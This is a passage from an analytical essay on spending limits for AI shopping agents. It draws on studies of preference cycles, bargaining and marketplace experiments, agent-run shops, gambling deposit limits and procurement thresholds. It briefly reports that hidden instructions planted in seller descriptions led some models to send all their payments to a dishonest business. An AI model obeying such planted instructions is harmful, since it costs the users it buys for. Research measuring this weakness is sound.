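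These results show weak security rather than exploitable preferences. The attacks somewhat resemble a money pump, because the agent agrees to one small step after another and ends up with nothing useful. But the agent continues because it believes the next step will help, and it generally can't see how many resources it has used so far. A coherent agent with the same false belief would also continue.

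Agents can run up large bills without an attacker. In the overruns that *Token Budgets* catalogues, the most common pattern was an agent that kept retrying after a failure, and the largest reported loss was about $2,150.

### Budgets in tokens, prices for data and approval for disclosure

Developers can limit the other resources as well. Concordat lets a developer set budgets in tokens, tool calls and dollars, and stops the agent when any of them reaches zero. It divides all three between an agent and its helpers in the same way, and a helper can't have an unlimited budget for anything that is limited for the agent it works for. Concordat counts tokens and tool calls itself, but it has no data on model prices, so the application has to report the dollars spent.

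A token budget would stop most of the computing attacks, but it would also make some ordinary tasks fail. When Zhang and colleagues tested 24 legitimate tasks, 13 succeeded under a fixed ten-cent cap and 22 succeeded under a policy that released more money when software could verify progress. Token limits can also miss part of the cost. Some models produce hidden reasoning that providers charge for, and *Token Budgets* warns that the usual cap on output doesn't limit it.

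None of these budgets measures what a tool call does. A call that sends a passport number or accepts a two-year contract counts the same as one that checks the weather.

A second reply is to put a price on data and charge it to the budget. If a phone number counts as $2, a date of birth as $5 and an address as $5, the first free round of headphone swaps uses $12 of the $90. The seller can still take all three facts, but the user's record now shows the charge. The prices are hard to choose, because fixed prices added together will be too low for facts that are dangerous in combination. If any price is too low, the agent will treat giving up the data as a good trade.

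The software must also recognise disclosures. Liu could do this by giving each user distinctive details, such as an invented licence number, and searching the agent's messages for them. That search would miss paraphrases and any limit that the agent reveals through its offers.

Differential privacy gives the randomised negotiator an exact way to count that kind of leak. It guarantees that changing the private limit changes the probability of any set of visible offers by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The ε values add up like spending, so ten offers at ε = 0.1 each use at most 1 in total, which keeps the factor to at most about 2.7. However, the guarantee covers only the behaviour that the mechanism randomises, so an agent can still reveal its exact limit by writing "my limit is $200".

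A third response is to require approval before the agent discloses anything sensitive. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable format in which each rule allows an action, forbids it or sends it to a person to decide. A user could forbid the agent from sharing a passport number and require approval for each use of a home address. The format only expresses the rules, so separate software has to enforce them.

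Approval requests also take up time, which the user may be using the agent to save. In Liu's benchmark, asking the user takes one of the agent's turns, but there is no further penalty for interrupting, however often the agent asks. Tang and colleagues found that people who supervised an agent helped it avoid dark patterns, but that supervision narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. At 30 seconds each, 40 requests a month would take 20 minutes, and people who get that many may start approving them without reading them.

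Reputation and promises are harder still to put in a budget. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. One participant asked their agent not to haggle because the buyers and sellers were coworkers. Another participant's agent offered a free day with her dog, another agent accepted, and the two people kept the appointment. It cost no money but took part of each person's day. Both seem to have been happy with it, but a $100 limit would not stop an agent from arranging ten such days.

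### Selection when nobody measures the loss

Selection can act on computing costs fairly easily because the provider sends a bill. The incidents in *Token Budgets* came to light partly because users complained about unexpected charges. A leaked date of birth produces no bill, and if someone misuses it a year later, the user probably won't know which agent or shop was responsible.

Users can overlook even financial losses. When Anthropic gave some employees a weaker model, that model sold the same items for less than the stronger model did and paid more for them. Employees still rated its deals 4.06 for fairness on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, compared with 4.05 for the stronger model. Of the 28 people who had each model once in markets that mixed the two, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

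Selecting agents by how much money they save can favour the worse one. Suppose agent X saves a user $3 a month more than agent Y by trading personal details for discounts, and the user would have wanted $8 for those details. X looks $3 better on the statement but leaves the user $5 worse off. Training can also favour worse behaviour. In the first of Concordat's pressure tests with Haiku, 8 of the 13 tasks with unconfirmed changes still received full marks because the final booking matched the expected one. Training on those marks would give a model no incentive to wait for confirmation.

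Liu's results give some grounds for optimism. Models that reached more deals also tended to be more faithful to the user, with a rank correlation of 0.90, presumably because the weakest models were bad at both. A developer who picked the model with the most deals would therefore usually have picked one of the more discreet ones, even without measuring discretion. But 48% of all agreements still involved a breach of the user's limit, authority or confidence. The correlation also may not hold among stronger models if giving away data becomes a way to get better prices.

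Developers can measure some of these losses before release by planting false details, as Liu did, and checking which ones reach the other side. Similarly, a user can give the agent a different email address for each shop and see which addresses attract spam. This won't work for a date of birth if shops check it, because the user has to give every shop the same one.

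## Experiments with AI agents that choose, bargain and buy

The headphone agent is a made-up example, and the preferences of real shopping agents may not form such a neat cycle. Researchers have tested language models for such cycles, had them bargain and shop, and put them in charge of small businesses. The models are fairly consistent when they choose between clearly described options, but they still lose money, mostly for reasons other than preference cycles.

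### Choices under a fixed budget

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave four models much the same task that Choi and colleagues had given Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two accounts, with exchange rates that changed each round. In a second version, the model divided the points between itself and another player. Each model completed both versions 100 times. The table shows average scores on Afriat's efficiency index, where a perfectly consistent chooser scores 1.

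| Chooser | Two accounts | Sharing with another player |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People (range of averages in comparable studies) | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

No model could overspend, because the researchers threw out any answer that didn't add up to 100 points.

A high score here is only weak evidence that a model would shop well. A model scores 1 if it always splits its points evenly or always puts everything into the account with the better rate, whatever its user would have wanted. Each model could also see its earlier choices, which makes consistency easier. The two smaller models became less consistent when Wang and colleagues put all 25 questions into one prompt or offered a list of answers to choose from.

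*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that a shopper can score 1 on Afriat's index and still make contradictory choices. Suppose a shopper buys basket X for $5 when basket Y also costs $5, and later buys Y for $5 when X costs $4. Shrinking the budgets even slightly removes the first comparison, so the index is 1. But a trader could still make $1 on the $10 spent, a money pump index of 10%. Testers can avoid this by setting prices so that exact ties almost never happen.

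*Revealed Rationality* also proposes using the index in training. The developer would vary prices and incomes, score the model's choices and penalise any score below 1. Spending limits would not weaken this pressure towards coherence, because it would not depend on the model losing money.

### Looking for cycles

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) collected 60,000 choices from ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 for *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. They used gambles that psychologists had designed to produce cycles in people's choices. For example, one gamble offers a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00, the next an 8-in-24 chance of $4.75, and so on to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Someone might choose the larger prize when the odds are nearly equal but the better odds when the gap is wide, and so prefer each gamble to the next but the last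 to the first.

The researchers ran 600 statistical tests and found substantial evidence of intransitive choices in only 11 cases. All 11 came from model versions fine-tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations, the kind a shopping service would normally use. The models are old now, and they had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason first.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, on investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. The models answered without reasoning. On a transitivity index where 1 is perfect, four models scored 1, seven scored between 0.957 and 0.994, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857. No model preferred a portfolio with a lower return and higher risk.

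The models did much worse when the presentation changed. Many favoured one position when the two portfolios were identical. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the others often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm in position bias between identical options, since the user gets the same portfolio either way. They also corrected for this bias before measuring transitivity, by showing each pair in both orders and averaging. But a seller chooses the order, and could put the option it wants the agent to take in the favoured position. An agent that is consistent on average could therefore still choose in a cycle when the options are close in value.

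*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that preference cycles become rarer as models get larger, falling below 1% of sets of three options (triples) in the largest models tested. The paper treats each model as having one ranking plus random noise, so an occasional cycle is an accident. But a seller needs to find only one cycle to exploit, and at a rate of 1%, a shop with 50 products would have about 196 cycles among its 19,600 possible triples.

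Later evidence counts against the noise explanation. If a model has a single ranking plus independent noise, and picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this prediction in seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Every model violated it on every task, even when the question wording and option order stayed fixed.

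In one case, GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit. It chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete. A model can also fail the test without a cycle in its majority choices, as it would by picking A over C only 60% of the time in the example above.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent, like a committee that lets a different member decide each time. This explanation often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. It doesn't explain everything, because a single ranking fit Gemma 4 31B best on three of the four tasks, and that model failed the test too.

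A bad choice may also have nothing to do with preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates both a language model's preferences and how badly it acts on them. The method allows for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last action and occasional random lapses. The paper applies it to language models given 24 different personas in three games where private gain conflicts with the common good.

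Preferences inferred from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict what the models did in the games, although estimates from one game did help predict behaviour in the others. This should make developers wary of certifying a shopping agent based on a test like dividing points between accounts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise warns that results from such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject matter.

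### Are language models exploitable in principle?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that more training won't remove these inconsistencies. A language model produces its answer from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Picking the answer most likely to follow a question is a different task from picking the option with the highest expected value, and Goldstein thinks the first can't reliably substitute for the second.

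Goldstein's example can be applied to the headphones. Suppose the model gives a 40% probability to the ranking ABC (A first, C last) and 20% each to BCA, CAB and CBA. It then gives A a 60% probability of ranking above B, because ABC and CAB both put A ahead. The same calculation gives B 60% against C, and C 60% against A. If the software always outputs the most likely answer, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, as they did for the three directors choosing a supplier.

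Most software picks an answer at random according to the probabilities, rather than always taking the most likely one. The agent then accepts each swap in the cycle 60% of the time. If the seller can repeat an offer until the agent accepts, the seller needs five offers on average to complete a cycle, and about 150 to use up a $90 budget at $1 per swap.

The same reasoning applies to beliefs. Suppose two events can't both happen, and a model's most likely answers are a 30% chance for the first, 40% for the second, and 30% for either one. It would then pay $30 for a bet that returns $100 if the first happens and $40 for the same bet on the second, and it would sell a $100 bet on either one for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the model loses $40.

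Goldstein's argument holds only if the model is quite unsure. If one ranking has more than half the probability, the most likely answers all follow that ranking and contain no cycle. The four models with perfect transitivity scores in Buchanan and Foster's tests show that a model can be this sure, at least about portfolios. Goldstein expects models to stay uncertain because they learn to spread probability over many plausible continuations. That expectation is reasonable for text in general, but much less obviously so for a choice between paying $199 and $249 for the same sneakers.

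Random selection is harder to dismiss as a source of losses. Suppose an agent picks A over B 95% of the time, even when it has to pay $1 for each swap. A seller can offer B for A about 20 times until the agent accepts, then sell A back almost at once. Taking $90 this way would require about 950 offers. The agent's usual preferences contain no cycle, so it would pass a standard transitivity test. Limiting how many offers one seller can make would protect the user, but a payment mandate applies only to payments.

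Goldstein's headphone chooser would also satisfy one of the two definitions of transitivity that Song and colleagues tested, because that definition allows an agent to draw a new ranking for every question as long as each ranking is consistent. An agent that satisfies it can therefore still be money-pumped.

Both pumps depend on the agent considering each offer without seeing earlier ones. Goldstein accepts that a model could in principle be coherent within a single conversation, where it can see its earlier answers and stick to them. A shopping service that opens a new session for every offer loses this protection, but it could restore much of it by showing the agent a log of past offers and trades.

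Goldstein also suggests that people might use money pumps to drain a dangerous AI system's resources. This defence would be unreliable because the tests have found so few cycles.

### Bargaining with a budget in the prompt

The bargaining experiments test agents against a counterparty that is trying to get their money. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained with each other over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer knew the retail price, and the seller also knew an estimated wholesale price. Each pair bargained over each product under five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale price to 20% above the retail price.

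The prompt told the buyer to reject any offer above the budget, but no software blocked such deals. Buyers went over budget in 0.36% of cases with GPT-4o mini and 11.76% with Qwen2.5-7B. More capable models didn't always stay within budget more reliably, since o3 exceeded it in 2.73% of cases and o4-mini in 2.98%. Buyers overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, so the users at risk were those with the least to spend.

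Software that checked the payment would have stopped every one of these purchases. But it might not have cancelled the agreements, so a seller could still hold the user to a price the agent had accepted but couldn't pay.

The other losses happened within the budget. When the budget was 20% above the retail price, several models sometimes paid more than retail. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, although the prompt instructed buyers not to reveal it unless necessary. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini avoided this mistake.

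Even buyers that stayed below the retail price bargained less when they had more money. Average discounts differed by up to nearly nine percentage points across budgets, or almost $90 on a $1,000 laptop. Part of the gap may be automatic, because a buyer with a budget below the retail price can only buy at a discount. But Zhu and colleagues also saw buyers with large budgets accept the seller's price as soon as they could afford it.

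A spending limit can therefore raise what an agent pays if the agent treats the limit as a target. The user could avoid this by leaving the limit out of the agent's prompt and enforcing it only in the wallet. The agent might then waste time negotiating deals that the wallet blocks.

Zhu and colleagues also found that when DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did as the buyer, or $300 to $600 more on a $30,000 car. The choice of seller model affected discounts much more. With GPT-3.5 selling, the best and worst buyers got discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart, while with GPT-3.5 buying, the gap between sellers was 14.9 points. If this holds for newer models, shops have more reason than shoppers to pay for a better agent.

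The buyers incurred these losses by giving away information, settling early or ignoring an instruction, none of which requires cyclic preferences. Some also kept haggling until the 30-round limit after the seller had named its final price, which wasted computing rather than money.

### Picking from many offers

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested agents in a mock online shop with eight products on a page. In some tasks, the prompt stated a budget that only one product met, and nothing else enforced the limit. The latest models at the time, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, almost always chose that product.

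AI agents were less reliable when they had to notice a bargain themselves. In one test, the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. When the discount was 1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed the cheapest listing more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. The newer GPT-4.1 still missed small discounts about 9% of the time. Missing a 1% discount on a $50 item costs 50 cents, too little for most users to notice. Newer models improved anyway, presumably because developers were making them better at reading and comparing in general.

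Position on the page also had a large effect. Other things being equal, the odds that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product were about 3.4 times as high in the top row as in the bottom row. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the bottom row before an update and the top row after it, so an update can change a model's bias without reducing it.

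A shop could try to use an agent as a money pump by moving products around between visits, so that the agent prefers A one day and B the next. Allouah and colleagues didn't test this, but they had a seller's AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers. In a quarter of the experiments, one round of rewriting significantly raised the product's market share.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, where buyers and sellers can talk to each other. In the experiments, agents ordered meals or hired contractors for up to 100 customers from up to 300 businesses. A purchase had value only if it met all the customer's requirements. The experiments didn't include a spending cap.

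Suppose the right meal costs $20 and is worth $40 to a customer. An agent that buys it leaves the customer $20 better off, while an agent that spends $20 on a meal worth nothing to the customer leaves them $20 worse off. A $20 budget permits both purchases, so it limits the payment but doesn't prevent the wrong choice, which leaves the customer $40 worse off than the right one.

The agents' most expensive habit was taking the first offer they received, which they did 60% to 100% of the time, even when waiting would have let them compare offers. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This habit can protect an agent from some money pumps, but it also makes the agent miss a better and cheaper meal from a restaurant that responds slowly.

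When the number of search results agents received rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The drop was larger with the newer models, although Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A short allowlist might therefore help an agent choose well, as well as keeping out dishonest sellers.

Newer models resisted manipulation better. Some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions in their descriptions. The hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all of their payments to the dishonest business. The tricks barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5.

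### Trading against other models

The agents in these shops and negotiations don't get poorer when they choose badly, because each task starts afresh. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran markets in which wealth carried over. Each trader started with four shares and 100 units of cash, and could buy or sell over 30 periods. A share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05, or 14. Human traders in this kind of market often push the price far above that.

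Each market first consisted of 20 copies of one model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the price typically missed the true value by about 0.7, and with GPT-3.5 by about 5. In the human markets, the average price missed by about 21. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, also cites later experiments in which language models made errors more like those of people.

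The mixed markets are more useful for testing the market selection hypothesis. Henning and colleagues put four copies of each of six models in one market and ran it three times. The best model finished with an average of 690 and the worst with 669, about 3% less. GPT-3.5, which had priced the shares worst on its own, finished slightly ahead of GPT-4o, which had priced them almost perfectly.

If that 3% gap persisted and compounded, the worst model would need about 670 periods to fall to half the wealth of the best. Three markets are also too few to rule out luck in the ranking. The experiment provides no evidence that losses quickly remove bad traders, even without a monthly refill. Henning and colleagues gave every trader the same endowment, so they didn't test whether a tighter limit would slow selection further.

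### Agents in charge of a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent found products, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work. Its prompt included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The shop lost money. The agent ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent said it would stop offering discount codes, but brought them back within days.

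That reversal is the closest the shop came to showing inconsistent preferences, though it could also be forgetfulness or a wish to please whoever was asking. The $85 profit the shop refused wouldn't appear on any statement, and a spending limit couldn't have prevented that loss.

In a second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, gave the agent better tools for checking costs and added another AI agent as its manager. Weeks with a loss became rare. The newer models probably helped, but they can't be given all the credit because Anthropic also changed the tools and procedures.

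The AI manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, which is a reason for caution about having one AI approve another's spending. A veto protects the user only if whoever holds it judges purchases better than the agent does, and an approver built on a similar model is likely to be lenient in the same situations.

### The missing experiment

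No published experiment appears to have led a language model through a full cycle of paid swaps, or to have varied an enforced limit on an agent's purchases to see how its losses or choices change. In the closest work, Zhu and colleagues changed the budget in the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of capping an agent's computing costs.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) comes close to testing an approval rule. Its shopping agent can recommend a product, shortlist it, put it in the cart, go to checkout or buy it, and its prompt pushes it to finish the purchase without bothering the user. A second, cheaper model reads the shopper's stated concern and the product information. If it finds too little reason to buy, a controller lets the agent do no more than ask for confirmation. The controller restricts what the agent may do, not how much it may spend. Because it relies on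 a language model's judgment, a misleading product description could fool it, whereas a simple price check wouldn't be affected.

A direct test wouldn't be hard to build. Researchers could ask a model to choose between products in many pairs until they found a cycle in its preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A scripted seller could then offer the swaps in that cycle, charging a small fee for each. A wallet would enforce a spending limit of $10 for some agents and $100 for others. Telling only half the agents about the limit would show whether knowing it changes how they choose.

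The test would need a comparison group, since an agent might pay for swaps simply because it tends to accept whatever a seller proposes. Researchers could offer the same number of paid swaps among products that the model ranks consistently. If agents paid just as often to move down that ranking, the cycle would not explain their losses. Researchers could also run each version both in one long conversation and in separate sessions, to test Goldstein's suggestion that a model can stay coherent when it sees its earlier answers.

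## Evidence from people and organisations under spending limits

For decades, people have spent money under much the same kinds of rules as shopping agents. Gambling companies cap what customers can deposit or lose. Governments let officials make small purchases fairly freely but require more paperwork and competition above a set amount. Gamblers lose money in many small steps, like the headphone agent, and officials spend someone else's money, as all shopping agents do. Neither case tests exploitable preferences, however, since a gambler may enjoy playing.

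### Asking gamblers to set a limit

Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, ran a randomised trial with Paf, a gambling company from Finland's Åland Islands. They followed 4,328 new customers for 90 days, and nearly all of the customers' play was on online slot machines. Paf asked one group to set a weekly deposit limit while registering, another just before their first deposit, and another just after it. A control group got no prompt but could find the option in a menu. Customers could choose any amount or decline. Decreases to a limit took effect at once, and increases took effect after seven days.

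| Group | Customers | Set a limit | Later raised or removed it (share of those who set one) | Lost money overall | Median loss of those who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 1,065 | 6.5% | 40.6% | 79.2% | 193 |
| Prompt at registration | 1,098 | 45.0% | 31.4% | 79.1% | 196 |
| Prompt before first deposit | 1,110 | 38.8% | 29.2% | 80.5% | 180 |
| Prompt after first deposit | 1,055 | 21.9% | 39.0% | 77.5% | 180 |

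The losses are on a scale where the median result for all customers is 100, because Paf kept the real amounts confidential.

Many more people set a limit when prompted, but losses hardly changed. Among customers who lost money, those given a prompt lost about 8% less than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% less to 7% more. For the most active tenth of customers, the interval runs from 30% less to 56% more, which is too wide to show whether the prompts reduced losses among the people with the most to lose.

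One reason is that customers could easily raise or remove their limits. Between 47% and 74% of the customers who set a limit reached it at least once, depending on the group. When they did, Paf declined the deposit with a message that included a link for changing the limit. About a third of those who set a limit after a prompt later raised or removed it. Only 74 of the 4,328 customers lowered theirs without ever raising or removing it.

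The trial tested the effect of prompting customers to set a limit rather than the effect of the limit, as Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge. The prompts led about 29 more customers in every hundred to set a limit. Even if each of these extra customers lost a fifth less as a result, the average loss would fall by only about 6%, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

Comparing people who set limits with people who don't can't replace a trial. Among the customers who lost money, those who set a limit at registration and kept it lost about a third less than those in the same group who set none. In the control group, customers who set and kept a limit lost nearly three times as much as those who set none. The limit can't explain both results. People who look for a limit without a prompt probably already know they spend too much.

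*Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior*, a 2025 study, covered 104,413 customers of Norsk Rikstoto, a Norwegian betting company. Customers whose limit in 2021 was at most 5,000 kroner spent an average of 7,885 kroner in 2023, compared with 12,320 kroner for those who had set no personal limit. The company can therefore use limits as a warning sign, but the limits may not have caused the lower spending, because careful gamblers may choose low limits.

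### Compulsory limits and play elsewhere

If people raise or remove voluntary limits, the obvious remedy is to make the limits compulsory. Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling company, sets a compulsory monthly limit on each customer's total losses across all its games. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* reports that a literature review by Delfabbro and King concluded that compulsory limits like Norway's might be the only effective way to reduce harm from excessive gambling. The review also warned that high-risk gamblers might move to less regulated operators.

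In a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers, four-fifths liked the spending limit, and very few reported gambling with other companies after reaching it. However, the respondents were people who still had Norsk Tipping accounts and chose to answer, and their answers don't show how much they lost elsewhere.

Turnover figures are less reassuring. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* cites a 2019 Norwegian study in which the 2.1% of people with a gambling problem accounted for 17% of turnover on legal gambling but 46% of turnover at foreign companies. These people may have preferred foreign sites before the limit existed, so the gap doesn't prove that the limit drove them there. But a limit at Norsk Tipping can't protect them on those sites. The paper's own analysis of 40,000 Norsk Tipping customers found that for several products, the top 5% of players accounted for more than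 half of all losses. If even a few of these players moved to foreign sites, Norsk Tipping's records could show a large fall in losses even if the players' total losses hadn't changed.

In most of Europe, gamblers can get around a limit without using a foreign site, by opening accounts with several companies. *Limit-setting in online gambling*, a 2025 review of 30 countries, found that limits applied to one operator at a time everywhere except Germany. Someone with a €100 limit at each of five companies can lose €500, just as an agent with two wallets can spend two budgets. In Norway and Finland, one operator's limit covered the whole legal online market because that operator was a state monopoly.

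At the time of the Paf trial, Finland's gambling monopoly, Veikkaus, capped losses on fast games at €1,000 a day or €2,000 a month. Paf could also serve customers in mainland Finland, and Veikkaus's caps didn't apply to Paf's games. Ivanova and colleagues had no data on what Paf's customers did at other companies, so they couldn't tell whether anyone who stopped gambling at Paf had stopped altogether.

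Companies can also undermine limits themselves. *What do they say they are doing?*, a December 2025 study of Swedish operators' plans for protecting customers, found that operators often let customers exceed a limit if the customers said they could afford to. Operators typically enforced the limit when they couldn't reach the customer. A wallet that raised an agent's budget whenever the agent gave a plausible reason would have the same flaw.

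An enforced cap stops further losses from the account it covers. But none of these studies tracked the same people's losses across all operators before and after a cap, so they don't show how much compulsory limits reduce people's total losses.

### Did gamblers choose more carefully?

Limits might also make people more careful with what they can still spend. The Paf trial showed no sign of this, since the prompts changed neither total deposits nor the number of days people played. But slot machines are a poor test of whether limits improve people's choices. The odds favour the company, and on the most common machines each spin is independent of the last, so a careful player can do little except play less.

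Sports betting leaves more room for judgement. Broda, LaPlante and colleagues (2008), in *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling*, studied two years of records from 47,000 customers of bwin, a betting company that imposed deposit limits. Only 160 customers exceeded the limits. They placed more and larger bets than the others, and their betting became slightly worse afterwards. This suggests that hitting a cap did not teach them to be careful, although customers whose gambling was already escalating were also the most likely to hit it.

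Telling people about their losses, especially by phone, appears to have changed what they did with their money, whereas reaching a limit had no visible effect. In a randomised trial, Norsk Tipping phoned one group of its heaviest spenders, wrote to a second and did not contact a third, with 1,003 people in each group. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* reports that over a year, theoretical loss (the amount a customer would lose on average given the stakes and the company's advantage) fell by 30% in the phone group, 13% in the letter group and 7% in the third group. Customers in the phone group were also more likely to lower their own loss limits.

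### Contracts that stop just short of a threshold

Public buyers face a limit closer to an approval threshold. Officials can choose suppliers with little oversight for contracts below a certain value, but must follow a stricter procedure for larger ones. Officials who dislike that procedure have a reason to make contracts small enough to avoid it. Economists look for this by counting contracts of each size and checking whether unusually many fall just below the threshold, a pattern called bunching.

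Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found that US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016 clearly bunched just below the limit for using a simplified procedure. The limit rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in the 2011 fiscal year, and the bunching largely moved to just below the new limit.

Carril gives good reasons to doubt the simplest explanation for this pattern, that officials were dividing large contracts into pieces. The pattern was almost the same among offices that bought only once a year from a given firm. The total number of contracts also rose after the threshold went up, whereas it should have fallen if officials no longer needed to split so many.

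Under the lower threshold, officials seem to have bought less than they otherwise would, or not bought at all. Carril used changes in the number of contracts well away from the thresholds to estimate how many there would have been near them without the reform. The higher threshold led to about 4,100 more contracts a year, and officials would otherwise have abandoned about two-thirds of the extra purchases above $100,000. Carril puts the extra spending at $546 million a year in one passage and $526 million in another.

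Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, found that officials in Colombia both reduced the value of some contracts to stay below a threshold and divided others into several parts.

*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) studies a 2006 Czech reform that let officials choose which firms could bid for contracts below new thresholds. Contract values clustered just below the thresholds in construction and services, and to a lesser degree in goods. Among the manipulated contracts, the probability of a firm with anonymous owners winning tripled. Czech law at the time let companies issue shares without recording who held them, so an official could have awarded a contract to a firm they secretly owned.

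An earlier version, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), points out that officials might have had better reasons for avoiding open bidding, such as saving their organisation time and money or saving themselves work. But neither motive explains why firms that hide their owners win so much more often.

### What discretion cost and what it gained

A 2011 reform in Hungary let officials invite bids from a few chosen firms instead of holding an open auction for contracts expected to cost less than 25 million forints (about $90,000). *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2017) estimates that this discretion raised prices by 6% to 8% and led officials to choose firms that were 10% to 12% less productive. The raw productivity gap across the threshold was larger, at 32%, because officials who would have chosen less productive firms anyway were more eager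 to avoid auctions.

Officials were also willing to give up more contract value to avoid an auction when the contract involved a firm with ties to the governing party. Szucs calculates that the best threshold would have been around 6 million forints, or about $21,000. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024), likewise found that discretion benefited firms connected to the governing party.

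Carril reached almost the opposite conclusion about the United States. Once officials could use the simplified procedure for contracts between $100,000 and $150,000, cost overruns fell by $2,800 per contract (32% of the average), delays fell by 5.7 days (7%), and officials made 7.5% fewer changes after signing. Some of this could reflect a different mix of contracts, but the results hardly changed when Carril compared purchases of the same product by the same office.

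These results may conflict less than they appear to. Carril measured how contracts went after officials signed them, while Szucs measured prices and the productivity of the winning firms. A firm that an official knows well might finish on time and still charge too much.

The officials may also have been different. In Carril's model, some want a good deal for the government and others overpay because they are corrupt or lazy. Strict rules prevent the overpayment but burden everyone with paperwork. If a share m of purchases is in the hands of officials who overpay by W, and the strict procedure costs κ per purchase, then the rule pays for itself only if

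m × W > κ.

This leaves out the purchases that the rule discourages and any effect on quality, both of which Carril's model includes. Carril estimates that the paperwork costs $12,800 per contract on average and that well-intentioned officials handle over 82% of purchases. With m at 18%, the other officials would have to overpay by more than $71,000 per contract to justify the procedure, which is hard to believe for a $100,000 contract. In Carril's full model, the best threshold is $345,000.

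Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* found that Italian officials with more freedom chose the same firms repeatedly without getting worse results. But *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (2018) found that a reform giving officials there more freedom led them to award more contracts to firms linked to local politicians and to less productive firms. Castro Mendez, Yarygina and Villalba Ortega found in *Discretionary Procurement Flexibilization* that looser rules in Chile during the COVID-19 pandemic made purchasing much faster. Unit prices rose for larger contracts but stayed stable for small ones, which supports the usual practice of checking large purchases more strictly.

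### Orders split to fit a purchase card

US government employees make many small purchases with official payment cards. The rules forbid splitting an order to stay under a card's limit, but auditors keep finding split orders. FEDweek, a publication for federal employees, describes a case from an audit of the Department of Veterans Affairs in which someone bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900, then bought another 16 from the same seller 22 minutes later. FEDweek also reports that a manager at the Commerce Department had five employees split monthly telephone and internet bills across their cards. The *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026), by city auditors in Anchorage, Alaska, reports the same practice there.

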